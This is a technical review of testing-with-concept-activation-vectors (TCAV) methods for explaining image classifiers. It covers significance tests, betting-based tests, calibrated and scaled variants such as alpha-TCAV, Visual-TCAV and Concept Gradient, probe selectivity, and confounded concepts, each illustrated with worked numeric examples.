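| ACE command on GitHub | 40 | Random concepts | Not in the command | One, mixed4c |
| Captum's image tutorial | 4 | The same CAVs reversed | 0.05 | Three, each separately |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 30 | Random CAVs | 0.01 | Late layers, except those with only a linear map after them |
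| *E-TCAV* | 30 | Not stated | 0.05 | Penultimate layer as a proxy for the final block |
| LIT | Not stated | Random examples | Not stated | Preferably the one closest to the prediction |

Nicolson and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the concept scores and random scores to have different variances. This is sensible because concept scores often cluster near 1 while random scores vary widely.

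Sources give conflicting advice on which layers to use. LIT and *E-TCAV* recommend layers towards the end of the network, but Nicolson and colleagues leave out those where a single score can only be 0 or 1.

The number of runs and the threshold can determine whether a concept counts as significant. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the analyst always tests against 0.5. With two or four runs, the result is far from significant. With 30 runs, p is about 0.04, so the result is significant at *E-TCAV*'s threshold but not at Nicolson and colleagues'. With 500 runs, it is significant at every threshold in the table. A paper that reports a "significant" concept should therefore state all of these settings.

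### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace the t-test and the TCAV score with a different approach. They measure how much of a concept each image contains by projecting the image's activation onto a concept vector. The vector can be a CAV, or it can come from encoding the concept's name with a model such as CLIP. They then test whether the model's output for a class is statistically related to that amount. They define three null hypotheses:

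- **Global:** across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- **Global conditional:** the output is independent of the concept once the amounts of the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be related to the output for "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Local conditional:** for one particular image, adding the concept to a set of known concepts doesn't change the distribution of the output.

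Statistical dependence is different from sensitivity. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the logit equals the first, and the concept vector is (0, 1). Every sensitivity is zero, so the TCAV score is 0. But if the two numbers tend to rise together across images, the output is still statistically dependent on the amount of the concept. Teneggi and Sulam show in a lemma that a classifier at right angles to a concept need not be independent of it.

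The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The idea comes from *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), in which anyone who claims that a probability distribution is correct must offer bets at the prices it implies. A sceptic who multiplies her money through these bets has evidence against the claim. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) applied this idea to comparing two samples, and Teneggi and Sulam build on that work.

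The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After round t her wealth is

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t)

Here v_t is the fraction of her wealth she bets and κ_t is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If she bets half and the payoff is 0.6, her wealth grows by 30%.

Each round of the global test uses two new images. If one has an output of 8 and a stripe amount of 0.6, and the other has an output of 2 and an amount of 0.1, swapping the amounts gives the artificial pairs (8, 0.1) and (2, 0.6). A function learned from earlier rounds scores how typical each pairing is of data in which output and concept are dependent. The payoff is positive if the real pairs score higher than the swapped ones. If output and concept are independent, the real and swapped pairings are equally likely, so the expected payoff is zero.

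The bettor rejects the null hypothesis when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If her wealth grows 30% per round, that takes 12 rounds. If the null hypothesis is true, her expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if more than 5% of bettors reached 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. The chance of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often she checks her wealth. With an ordinary t-test, an analyst who keeps adding runs until p falls below 0.05 has a much higher chance of a false positive.

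When there are many concepts, the method raises the threshold to control the false discovery rate. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. The false discovery rate stays controlled even if the concepts are related.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects the null hypothesis for each one, since a stronger dependence usually takes fewer images to detect. This gives some information about size that a p-value lacks. But the number of images needed also depends on the betting strategy and on the kernel, the function that measures how similar two data points are. The ranking has no statistical guarantees yet.

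The clearest results come from a network that counts coloured digits in synthetic pictures. By design, the number of red threes was independent of the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens, so blue twos and purple sevens were coherent but irrelevant concepts. Over 100 repetitions, the global test controlled false positives for both and consistently ranked them last. The conditional test needed more data. With only 100 samples, it wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives. With one type of kernel, it almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

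Teneggi and Sulam then tested eight models that combine images and text. For each of ten animal species, they ranked 20 attributes, ten common in the species and ten absent from it, and checked how many of the top ten were common ones. The global test had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear model built on concepts. With ten picks and ten correct attributes out of 20, F1 is the share of picks that are correct, so random guessing would average 0.5 and the best score is only 0.15 above chance. The benchmark is also imperfect because an attribute absent from a species can still matter to a model, for example as evidence against that species.

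On bird photographs, the local test reached an F1 of 0.93 when it conditioned on one other concept and 0.88 with four. For this experiment, Teneggi and Sulam used human labels for the concepts instead of the models' estimates, which made the task easier.

The conditional and local tests need to sample realistic concept amounts or activations, and a poor sampler can undermine the error guarantee. The guarantee also applies to whatever concept vector is supplied, even a poor one. If the vector is a CAV trained on 50 unrepresentative pictures, the test can correctly detect that the output depends on a direction that doesn't represent the concept. Even an activation's projection onto a random direction will usually be somewhat related to the output, because both are computed from that activation. In Teneggi and Sulam's animal examples, the global test found most attributes important, including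 many that the species lacked.

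## Scores adjusted for uncertainty and scale

A significance test doesn't change the TCAV score it accompanies. Some researchers have changed the score itself, either to show how certain each image's contribution is or to give the result a unit.

### Probabilities instead of votes

An image's vote in the original score depends only on the sign of its sensitivity. α-TCAV, the method that Schnoor and colleagues propose, replaces the vote with

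Φ(α · S)

Here S is the image's sensitivity, Φ is the bell-curve function from the discussion of sample sizes, and α controls how steeply the vote rises around zero. A very small α gives every image a vote near 0.5, and a very large α returns the votes to 0 or 1. The tanh that Abraham and colleagues applied to sensitivities has a similar shape, but its effect depends on the length of the CAV. α-TCAV instead sets the steepness according to the noise in the sensitivity.

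Some images have noisier sensitivities than others, so a single α doesn't suit a whole class. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard error τ, the standard deviation it would have if the analyst kept redrawing her concept examples and counterexamples. The class score is the average over the images of

Φ(κ · S/τ)

where κ is a number that the analyst chooses.

With a difference-of-means CAV, τ is easy to compute. The analyst takes the dot product of the image's gradient with each example's activation, then finds the variance of these products separately for the concept examples and the counterexamples. τ² is the sum of the two variances, each divided by the number of examples in its group. The ratio S/τ is then the usual statistic for comparing the means of two groups.

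Suppose an image has S = 0.2 and τ = 0.4, so S/τ is 0.5. The image counts as 1 in the original score, but as Φ(0.5), or 0.69, in the adjusted score with κ = 1. If an analyst starts by treating all values of the true sensitivity as equally likely, then after observing S, her distribution for the true value is a bell curve with mean S and standard deviation τ. Here, 69% of the area under that curve lies above zero, so 0.69 is the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the data) that the true sensitivity is positive.

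The other recommended choice, κ = 1/√(s − 1), reproduces the average result of splitting the same examples into s runs. Each run uses fewer examples, so its sensitivity scatters around S with a standard deviation of τ√(s − 1). For five runs, κ is 1/2 and the vote is Φ(0.25), or 0.60. This is each run's chance of having a positive sensitivity, given the CAV from all the examples. For two runs, κ is 1, so the posterior probability has the same expected value as the average of two half-sized runs.

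The four zebra images from the first example show the effect of dividing by τ. The table uses the unscaled CAV (3, 4), computed from ten concept examples and ten counterexamples. Within each group, the two activation numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 16.

| Zebra image | Gradient | S | τ | S/τ | Original vote | Vote with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1.34 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.99 |
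| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.61 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 8 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.99 |

The class score falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.74. Images 2 and 3 have votes equally far from 0.5, although the sensitivity of image 2 is five times as large. This is because their gradients lie along the same line, and lengthening a gradient multiplies S and τ by the same factor. Multiplying the gradient of image 4 by 100 would also leave its vote at 0.99. The new score depends on the size of each sensitivity relative to its noise but, like the original score, does not depend on the length of the gradient.

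The adjusted score solves some earlier problems. An image with a gradient of zero counts as 0.5 instead of as negative. When only a linear map follows the layer, the score can be any number between 0 and 1, because all images share one value of S/τ. τ also includes the variation between concept pictures, which the usual t-test leaves out. In the linear example, 91% of random concept sets passed that test with 500 runs. With κ = 1, only about 5% of them would score below 0.025 or above 0.975.

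### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores in their experiment on bird photographs from CUB, a collection with labelled attributes. They trained a nonlinear classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-18, using three random seeds. For ten attributes and ten species, they computed four scores on each of the 250 redraws described earlier: the original score, the average of five runs, and the smooth score with κ = 1/2 and with κ = 1.

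The original score was always the most variable, and the smooth score with κ = 1/2 was the least. The average of the κ = 1/2 score closely followed the five-run average. The choice of score hardly affected the ranking of concepts. Rank correlations were close to 1 between the κ = 1/2 score and the five-run average, and between the κ = 1 score and the original score.

To check the probabilities, the researchers used the sign of each image's sensitivity along a more precise reference CAV, built from separate photographs, as the right answer. They measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The calculation left out images whose reference sensitivity was within 2.576 standard errors of zero, so it provides little evidence about the borderline images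 for which a smooth vote matters most.

Setting κ = 1 gave the best Brier scores against the pooled reference, which subtracts the average of all birds without the attribute from the average of all birds with it. Setting κ = 1/2 was generally more robust against the species-balanced reference, which makes this comparison within each species and then averages the differences.

The two references can disagree. For example, suppose the first activation number is 1 for birds with a white belly and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for gulls and 0 for others. Suppose also that gulls make up 80% of the white-bellied birds and 20% of the rest.

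| Reference | CAV | Sensitivity for a gradient of (0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6) | −0.1 |
| Species-balanced | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

The pooled CAV points partly towards gulls. If the analyst trains on pooled examples, more data will push her smooth score towards 0 and make her almost certain of an answer that is wrong for white bellies within a species. In the experiment, the class-level error of some smooth scores, measured against the balanced reference, similarly rose modestly as the number of examples grew. Smoothing can account for chance in the choice of examples, but it can't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction on average.

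### One CAV or several runs

Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging several modest runs, which minimises how much the score varies when the analyst repeats the procedure. Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the score is from the one that unlimited examples would give, and they advise training one CAV on all the examples and smoothing the votes.

The next table extends the earlier comparison of ways to use 1,000 examples. The right answer is 1 for the same weak concept (μ/σ = 0.05) and most naturally 0.5 for a neutral concept.

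| Method | Weak concept: expected score | Weak concept: standard deviation | Weak concept: typical distance from 1 | Neutral concept: typical distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, original vote | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| One CAV, κ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 5 runs of 200 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| One CAV, matched to 5 runs | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 20 runs of 50 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
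| One CAV, matched to 20 runs | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Each matched score has the same average as the runs it is matched to but varies less. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower. This is because the average of five runs depends partly on which examples landed in which run, and the smooth score averages over those chance assignments. An analyst who wants the caution of 20 runs can therefore get it with less computation by lowering κ. She still has to choose how cautious to be, because κ = 1 is closest to the right answer for the weak concept but, among the smooth scores, furthest from it for the neutral one.

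The proof assumes that CAVs follow a normal distribution with a known covariance and that the CAV from all the examples is the average of the CAVs from the runs. CAVs computed as differences of means meet the second condition, but those from support vector machines generally don't. Support vector machines also lack a simple formula for τ, so the analyst would have to estimate it by retraining the classifier on resampled examples, which would use up much of the computation saved.

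Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same concept pictures in every run and divide only the random examples, whereas Schnoor and colleagues divide both. An analyst can imitate the first procedure by leaving the concept pictures' term out of τ. The score will then be steadier, but it will apply only to those concept pictures.

For difference-of-means CAVs, there is a strong case for using a single CAV instead of averaging over runs. Averaging is still reasonable for CAVs from a support vector machine, as long as the analyst keeps the run size fixed and reports it.

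### What "calibrated" means here

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Schnoor and colleagues call the score with κ = 1 calibrated in this sense, as the probability that an image's sensitivity would be positive if the analyst had unlimited examples from the same two sources. They describe the score as the probability that the concept contributes to the prediction, which is a broader claim than the formula supports.

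The calibration also depends on the flat prior, which treats a true sensitivity of 1,000 as no less likely than one of 0.1. Suppose the true sensitivities follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. Among images with S/τ = 2, the score implies that 98% have a positive true sensitivity, but only 92% do. An analyst who expects mostly small effects should therefore use a smaller κ. In this case the correct value is 1/√2, which is also the value that matches three runs.

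The score with κ = 1 is closely related to a p-value. A one-sided test of whether the sensitivity is above zero has a p-value of 1 − Φ(S/τ), so a vote of 0.69 corresponds to p = 0.31. Like a p-value, the score depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. The table shows two images as the number of examples grows, with observed sensitivities held constant.

| Examples | τ | Vote if S = 0.2 | Vote if S = 0.02 |
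|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 100 times as many | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 times as many | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With enough data, the vote is 1 for any positive effect and 0 for any negative effect, however small. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 at every sample size, rather than settling at 0.5, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in ten.

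Averaging votes over a class also makes the score ambiguous. A score of 0.7 may mean that 70% of the images almost certainly have a positive sensitivity and the rest almost certainly don't, or that every image has a vote of 0.7. More examples wouldn't change the score in the first case but could change it a lot in the second. A histogram of the votes would distinguish the two cases.

The score matched to repeated runs is easier to compare between studies, as long as the run size stays fixed, because two laboratories that use the same run size estimate the same quantity. If an analyst always matches to runs of 50 and counts more runs as her data grow, the score for the weak concept in the earlier table settles at 0.64, the chance that a run of 50 finds a positive sensitivity. That chance measures the effect relative to the noise. It seems a usable interpretation of the score, although Schnoor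 and colleagues write that this version "lacks a practical interpretation".

### Visual-TCAV: a share of the logit

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a concept contributes to a class's logit in a single image. The method works at layers of an image classifier whose activation is a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel has one number for every position in the picture. The calculation combines three ingredients:

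- **Channel weights, p.** The analyst computes a difference-of-means CAV and averages it over positions, which leaves one number per channel. She sets negative numbers to zero and divides the rest by the largest, so the weights run from 0 to 1.
- **A concept map, M.** This shows where the concept appears in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical response of the counterexamples sets the bottom of the scale, and that of the concept examples sets the top.
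- **Logit contributions, A.** Integrated gradients divide the rise in the class logit, from an all-zero activation to the image's actual one, among the channels and positions. The method keeps only positive contributions and rescales them to add up to the class's rise divided by the largest rise of any class.

The attribution is then

Σ over positions of M × (Σ over channels of p × A)

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and "zebra" has the largest rise of any class, so the contributions add up to 1.

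| Position | A for channel 1 (p = 1) | A for channel 2 (p = 0.5) | Weighted sum | M | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The attribution of stripes to "zebra" is 0.68. If "horse" had the same pattern of contributions but only half the rise, its attribution would be 0.34. Each attribution is a share of the largest rise in any logit, after weighting each channel and position by how well it matches the concept. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounts for more than half of the dalmatian logit by this measure.

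De Santis and colleagues compared their method with TCAV on small networks they trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a letter on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures, with a different letter for each class, and tested each network on pictures with the wrong letter. The more a network's accuracy fell, the more it must have relied on the letters. Their method's attributions broadly matched the falls in accuracy, whereas the TCAV scores of the networks trained with letters were high for both letters and objects.

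The comparison may disadvantage TCAV more than it appears to. De Santis and colleagues measured the attributions at the last convolutional layer, just before average pooling. If they computed TCAV there too, and only a linear map follows the pooling, each run's TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. Mean sensitivity would have been a fairer comparison, since it also keeps the magnitude.

Because the attribution keeps only positive contributions, a concept that counts against a class gets 0, the same as an irrelevant one. The attribution can also misrepresent a concept's share of the logit. If positive contributions total 30 and negative ones −20, the logit rises by 10. A concept that fully accounts for 15 of that 30 gets 0.5 for the top class, although it contributed more than the whole rise. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that attributions to different concepts don't add up to a total,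 because several concepts can share the same channels.

The channel weights depend on each channel's scale. Multiplying channel 2 by 10 and compensating in the next layer leaves the network's output and the contributions unchanged, but the weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 1). With the same concept map, the attribution falls from 0.68 to 0.42.

When a concept appears in only some images of a class, De Santis and colleagues average its attributions over just those images. For example, they measure "pews" on church interiors. The average reflects how important pews are in images that contain them, regardless of how common pews are in pictures of churches.

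### Concept Gradient: logits per unit of concept

In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) ask how much the class logit changes when the concept itself changes by one unit. They train a second model g to predict the concept, usually by fine-tuning the original network on concept labels. With f as the class logit, the concept gradient for one image is

∇g · ∇f ÷ ‖∇g‖²

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of g's gradient. Suppose g is linear with weights (3, 4), which have length 5. The shortest step that raises g by 1 is (3, 4)/25, or (0.12, 0.16). For an image whose logit gradient is (1, 0), this step raises the logit by 0.12. The original sensitivity for the same image is 0.6, because it measures the change per unit of distance and not per unit of concept.

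In one of the paper's examples, the output is 0.1 times one input plus a second input. The two inputs are also the two concepts, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. A hidden layer stores the first input divided by 100. At that layer, the original sensitivities are 10 and 1, which ranks the concepts in the wrong order. The concept gradients are 0.1 and 1, which match the concepts' actual effects on the output.

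This protection is incomplete when a concept involves several activation numbers. Suppose the concept output is the sum of two numbers and the logit equals the first. The shortest step that raises the concept output by 1 adds 0.5 to each number, so the concept gradient is 0.5. If an engineer multiplies the first number by 10 and adjusts both models to compensate, the concept gradient drops to 0.01, because the shortest step now changes mostly the second number. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how a layer represents its input.

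The meaning of the unit also depends on what g outputs. Doubling that output halves every concept gradient. If g gives a probability, one unit is the difference between certainly absent and certainly present. But g's slope is nearly zero for images where the concept is clearly present or clearly absent, so the formula divides by a tiny number and can give huge results.

Bai and colleagues tested their method, Concept Gradient, on the CUB bird photographs with 112 attributes. For each image, they ranked the attributes by importance and computed the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. Across three networks, this share was about 0.98 for Concept Gradient and 0.61 to 0.73 for TCAV. The paper's introduction reports a much smaller lead of 6%, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

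This test does not show that the scale is right either. Leaving out the division by ‖∇g‖² barely changed the result, from 0.9822 to 0.9818, so the advantage probably comes from the more flexible concept model. A method also scores higher on the test for listing attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network used them.

Another choice is whether to hold other concepts constant when measuring sensitivity to one. If the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁, the concept gradients calculated separately are 1 and 1.09. Calculated jointly, they are −9 and 10, because raising x₀ while keeping the second concept constant requires x₁ to fall by ten times as much. Both pairs are correct, but they measure different things. On the bird photographs, the joint version recovered only 31% of the labelled attributes, and Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts separately.

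### Standardised effect sizes

A common way to make numbers comparable is to divide them by a typical amount of variation. For TCAV, one candidate is the variation among random CAVs:

(average concept score − average random score) ÷ standard deviation of the random scores

The margin is measured in standard deviations of the random scores. If scores for stripes average 0.9 and scores for random CAVs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin is 1.33. The largest possible margin depends on the layer, though. If random scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability, their standard deviation is 0.5 and the margin cannot exceed 1. If they cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin can reach 10.

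Standard deviations are also hard to interpret when the random results aren't normally distributed. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) generates random directions by shuffling the labels of the concept examples. These directions are not normally distributed, and the paper finds that a t-test underestimates their variance. Reporting the percentage of random CAVs that score lower than the concept doesn't require assuming a normal distribution.

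*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) defines its TCAV effect as the difference without the division. Its standardised margins are part of the tests against known answers. Its 20 random runs compare one fixed random set with other random sets. At a layer followed only by a linear map, the average score of such a fixed set can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so subtracting it may shift every effect by an arbitrary amount.

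Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a concept direction to its activations, and research on it standardises the length of this added step instead. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) scales the direction to match the spread of the concept signal in the model, then measures the slope of the output as the step varies. In the toy example, if activations had a standard deviation of 3 along the CAV, a sensitivity of 0.6 would become 1.8 logits per standard deviation of the concept. This number depends on which inputs the analyst uses to measure the spread.

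*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes the step a fixed fraction of the activation's length and measures how the step changes the gap between two log-probabilities, such as those of words related to Paris and to Tokyo. This step is easy to compute, but the activation's length includes parts unrelated to the concept. If the next layer is linear, adding 100 to one activation number and correcting for it in that layer would lengthen every step without changing the model's output.

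Dividing the sensitivity by the spread of the logits is a simpler option for difference-of-means CAVs:

S ÷ standard deviation of the class logit

With an unscaled CAV, S estimates a difference between average logits, so dividing it by the logit's standard deviation within each group gives an effect size in standard deviations. In the linear example, the sensitivities against random photos are 2.5 for stripes and 4 for other textures, and the standard deviation is 3.61, so the effect sizes are 0.69 and 1.11. With 50 examples on each side, both concepts have a TCAV score of 1 for the average CAV and a smooth score above 0.999, so readers can't tell from either score that other textures have the larger effect.

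The spread has to come from a stated set of pictures. A set with many zebras would have a much larger spread in its zebra logits, which would make the same concept seem weaker. The earlier cautions about S still apply. In a deep network, S is only a local slope, and subtracting the same function of the activation from every logit can change S.

The table compares how the measures respond to changes that a reader would usually not want to affect them. It assumes that the CAVs are differences of means without rescaling, and that the next layer is adjusted to compensate for any change to the activations.

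| Measure | Unit | More examples | All logits × 2 | One activation number × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | Probability of a positive sensitivity | Each non-neutral vote tends to 0 or 1 | Same | Same |
| Visual-TCAV | Share of the largest logit rise | Settles | Same | Changes |
| Concept Gradient | Logits per unit of concept output | Settles if the concept model does | Doubles | Changes |
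| Margin over random CAVs | Standard deviations of random scores | Changes with run size | Same | Same |
| S ÷ spread of logits | Standard deviations of the logit | Settles | Same | Same |

To report both size and certainty, an analyst can attach an interval to the effect size. For stripes with 50 examples on each side, τ is 0.72, or 0.20 standard deviations of the logit. The effect size is 0.69, and two standard errors on either side give a range of 0.29 to 1.09. With 200 examples on each side and the same estimate, the range would narrow to 0.49 to 0.89.

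## Whether the score belongs to the named concept

An effect size with a narrow interval can still have the wrong label. An analyst may call a direction "stripes" because she collected striped pictures to define it, but the direction may also represent fabric, close-up framing or strong contrast.

### Encoded, captured and used

The statement "the network uses stripes to recognise zebras" combines three claims:

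- The layer encodes stripes, so its activations differ between striped pictures and similar pictures without stripes.
- The CAV captures that difference and little else.
- The zebra logit responds to that difference.

The TCAV score is evidence about only the last claim, and only for the direction the CAV actually has. Held-out accuracy is evidence about the other two but doesn't settle them. The table shows what an analyst can say with both numbers.

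| Held-out accuracy | Score near 0 or 1 | Score near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The layer separates the concept pictures from the counterexamples, and the logit mostly responds to the CAV in one direction | The layer separates the two sets, but the logit has no consistent response to the CAV |
| Low | The logit mostly responds in one direction, but to a CAV that barely separates the two sets, so the score is weak evidence about the concept | Nothing follows about the concept |

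Even when the accuracy is high and the score is near 1, something other than stripes may separate the two sets. A score of exactly 0 may also mean that the logit doesn't respond at all.

A neutral or low score has several possible explanations, and the analyst can often tell them apart with further tests.

| Explanation | What she would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The layer doesn't encode the concept | Even a flexible, non-linear classifier fails on held-out pictures |
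| The layer encodes the concept non-linearly | A flexible classifier succeeds where a linear one does poorly |
| The CAV captures the concept badly | The score changes with more examples or better-matched ones |
| The prediction doesn't use the concept | The sensitivities stay close to zero even with a good CAV |

TCAV can miss even a very strong effect when the concept is encoded non-linearly. Suppose one activation number is either 2 or −2 for striped pictures, equally often, and 0 for all others, and the zebra logit is the square of that number. Stripes then raise the logit from 0 to 4, but a linear classifier can apply only one cut-off to the number, so it sorts at most 75% of a balanced set correctly. The zebra images at 2 have a gradient of 4 and those at −2 have a gradient of −4, so the TCAV score is 0.5 whichever way the CAV points. Concept Gradient, Bai and colleagues' method, would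 correctly find 4 logits per unit of concept in every striped picture if its concept model learned a quarter of the number's square.

### Accuracy as evidence

Accuracy on the training pictures is almost no evidence that the classifier has found the named concept. The average-pooling layer of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers for each picture, so an analyst with 30 striped pictures and 30 random ones is fitting 60 points with 2,048 weights and a constant. Requiring an output of 1 for each striped picture and −1 for each random one gives 60 equations with 2,049 unknowns. These equations have a solution as long as no point lies in the flat space through the others. This holds even if she assigns the labels by tossing a coin, so she should expect 100% training accuracy for any concept, including a meaningless one.

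Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, but it is unreliable with few pictures. A classifier that guesses will sort at least 14 of 20 held-out pictures correctly about 6% of the time, so 70% accuracy on 20 pictures is weak evidence. Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy in their experiments on synthetic shapes and everyday photos.

Researchers who study language models have the same problem with probes, which are classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a control task. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe should succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy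 on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy, which is some support for using linear classifiers to compute CAVs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, though it would support only that claim about encoding. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is then pure memorisation, so the control task is a poor match for the real one.

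*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe reached about 94.3% on the real task and 74.48% on the control task. This 19.8-point gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode the answer to a random task. An activation that identifies the word already contains most of what a probe needs to look up its random tag.

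Control tasks don't transfer directly to pictures. If every picture gets its own random label, no classifier can do better than 50% on held-out pictures, so subtracting the control accuracy adds no information. The control needs something that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a useful example. Its probes predict whether patching an internal state from a language model's reasoning chain will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

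An analyst with skin photographs from several hospitals could shuffle the concept labels within each hospital. If a classifier trained on the shuffled labels is nearly as accurate as the original, the CAV mostly separates hospitals.

### When the more accurate classifier has the worse direction

Training a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which isn't always the direction in which the concept changes the activation. *Navigating Neural Space* attributes this to "distractor" directions, signals unrelated to the concept that the classifier's weights pick up because they help separate the sets.

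Suppose the first activation number is the picture's brightness plus some noise, plus 2 if the picture is striped. The second number is just the brightness. Brightness and noise follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Adding stripes to a picture changes only the first number, so the concept direction is (1, 0). But the best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1).

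Now suppose the zebra logit has a gradient of (1, 2) for every image.

| CAV, scaled to length 1 | Held-out accuracy | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| Best classifier, (0.71, −0.71) | 84% | −0.71 | 0 |

Adding stripes raises the logit by 2, so the less accurate CAV gives the right sign. The more accurate CAV, which uses the classifier's weights, is better for detecting stripes, but moving an activation along it also makes the activation represent a darker picture, which lowers the logit more than the stripes raise it. An analyst who chose between these CAVs by held-out accuracy would therefore get the wrong sign.

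The difference of means is reliable here because the striped pictures are no brighter on average than the others. Suppose they are brighter by 3 on average, and the gradient is (1, −2). Adding stripes still raises the logit by 2, but the difference of means is (5, 3), which gives a sensitivity of −1. The best classifier has weights of about (2, −1.67) and gives a sensitivity of about 5.3, which has the right sign. The difference of means therefore protects against distractors that vary within both sets, but not against features whose averages differ between the sets.

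*E-TCAV* concludes from its high necktie scores that both kinds of CAV point in the right direction. These scores are weak evidence, since at the pooling layer half of all random directions would also score 1. A better check is to add the concept to real pictures, measure how the activation moves, and compare that movement with the CAV.

### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues tested how correlation between two concepts in the training data affects their CAVs. They trained networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red. In the third, all triangles are red and all red shapes are triangles. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose from each version to the next. In the third, it was close to the similarity between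 repeated CAVs for the same concept.

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which by definition has nothing to do with colour. Only stripes and triangles had high scores at several layers in the first version, but red did too in the second.

The concept pictures alone can produce this result. In the second version, every red shape in a "red" picture must be a triangle. Suppose a layer has just two numbers, the share of red shapes and the share of triangles, and the class logit has the gradient (0, 3), so it doesn't depend on colour. The table assumes three colours and four shapes, with all permitted combinations equally common.

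| Version | Average "red" picture | Average counterexample | CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | (1, 0.25) | (0.33, 0.25) | (0.67, 0) | 0 |
| Only triangles can be red | (1, 1) | (0.11, 0.33) | (0.89, 0.67) | 2 |

In the second version, red scores 1 although the network ignores it. Using only blue and green triangles as counterexamples fixes this, because the CAV becomes (1, 0) and the sensitivity becomes 0. The data in the third version don't allow this fix, because the pictures for "red" and for "triangle" both show only red triangles. The two CAVs therefore have to be nearly identical, and their high cosine gives no further information about the network.

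Nicolson and colleagues argue that the high score for red is misleading because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contain striped triangles. A network that relied on colour alone would have missed the blue ones. But the network could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle, since doing so causes no errors when every red shape is a triangle. Testing it on striped red squares would show whether it does.

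Real photographs have the same problem in a milder form. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the hedge pictures were taken next to a path or road.

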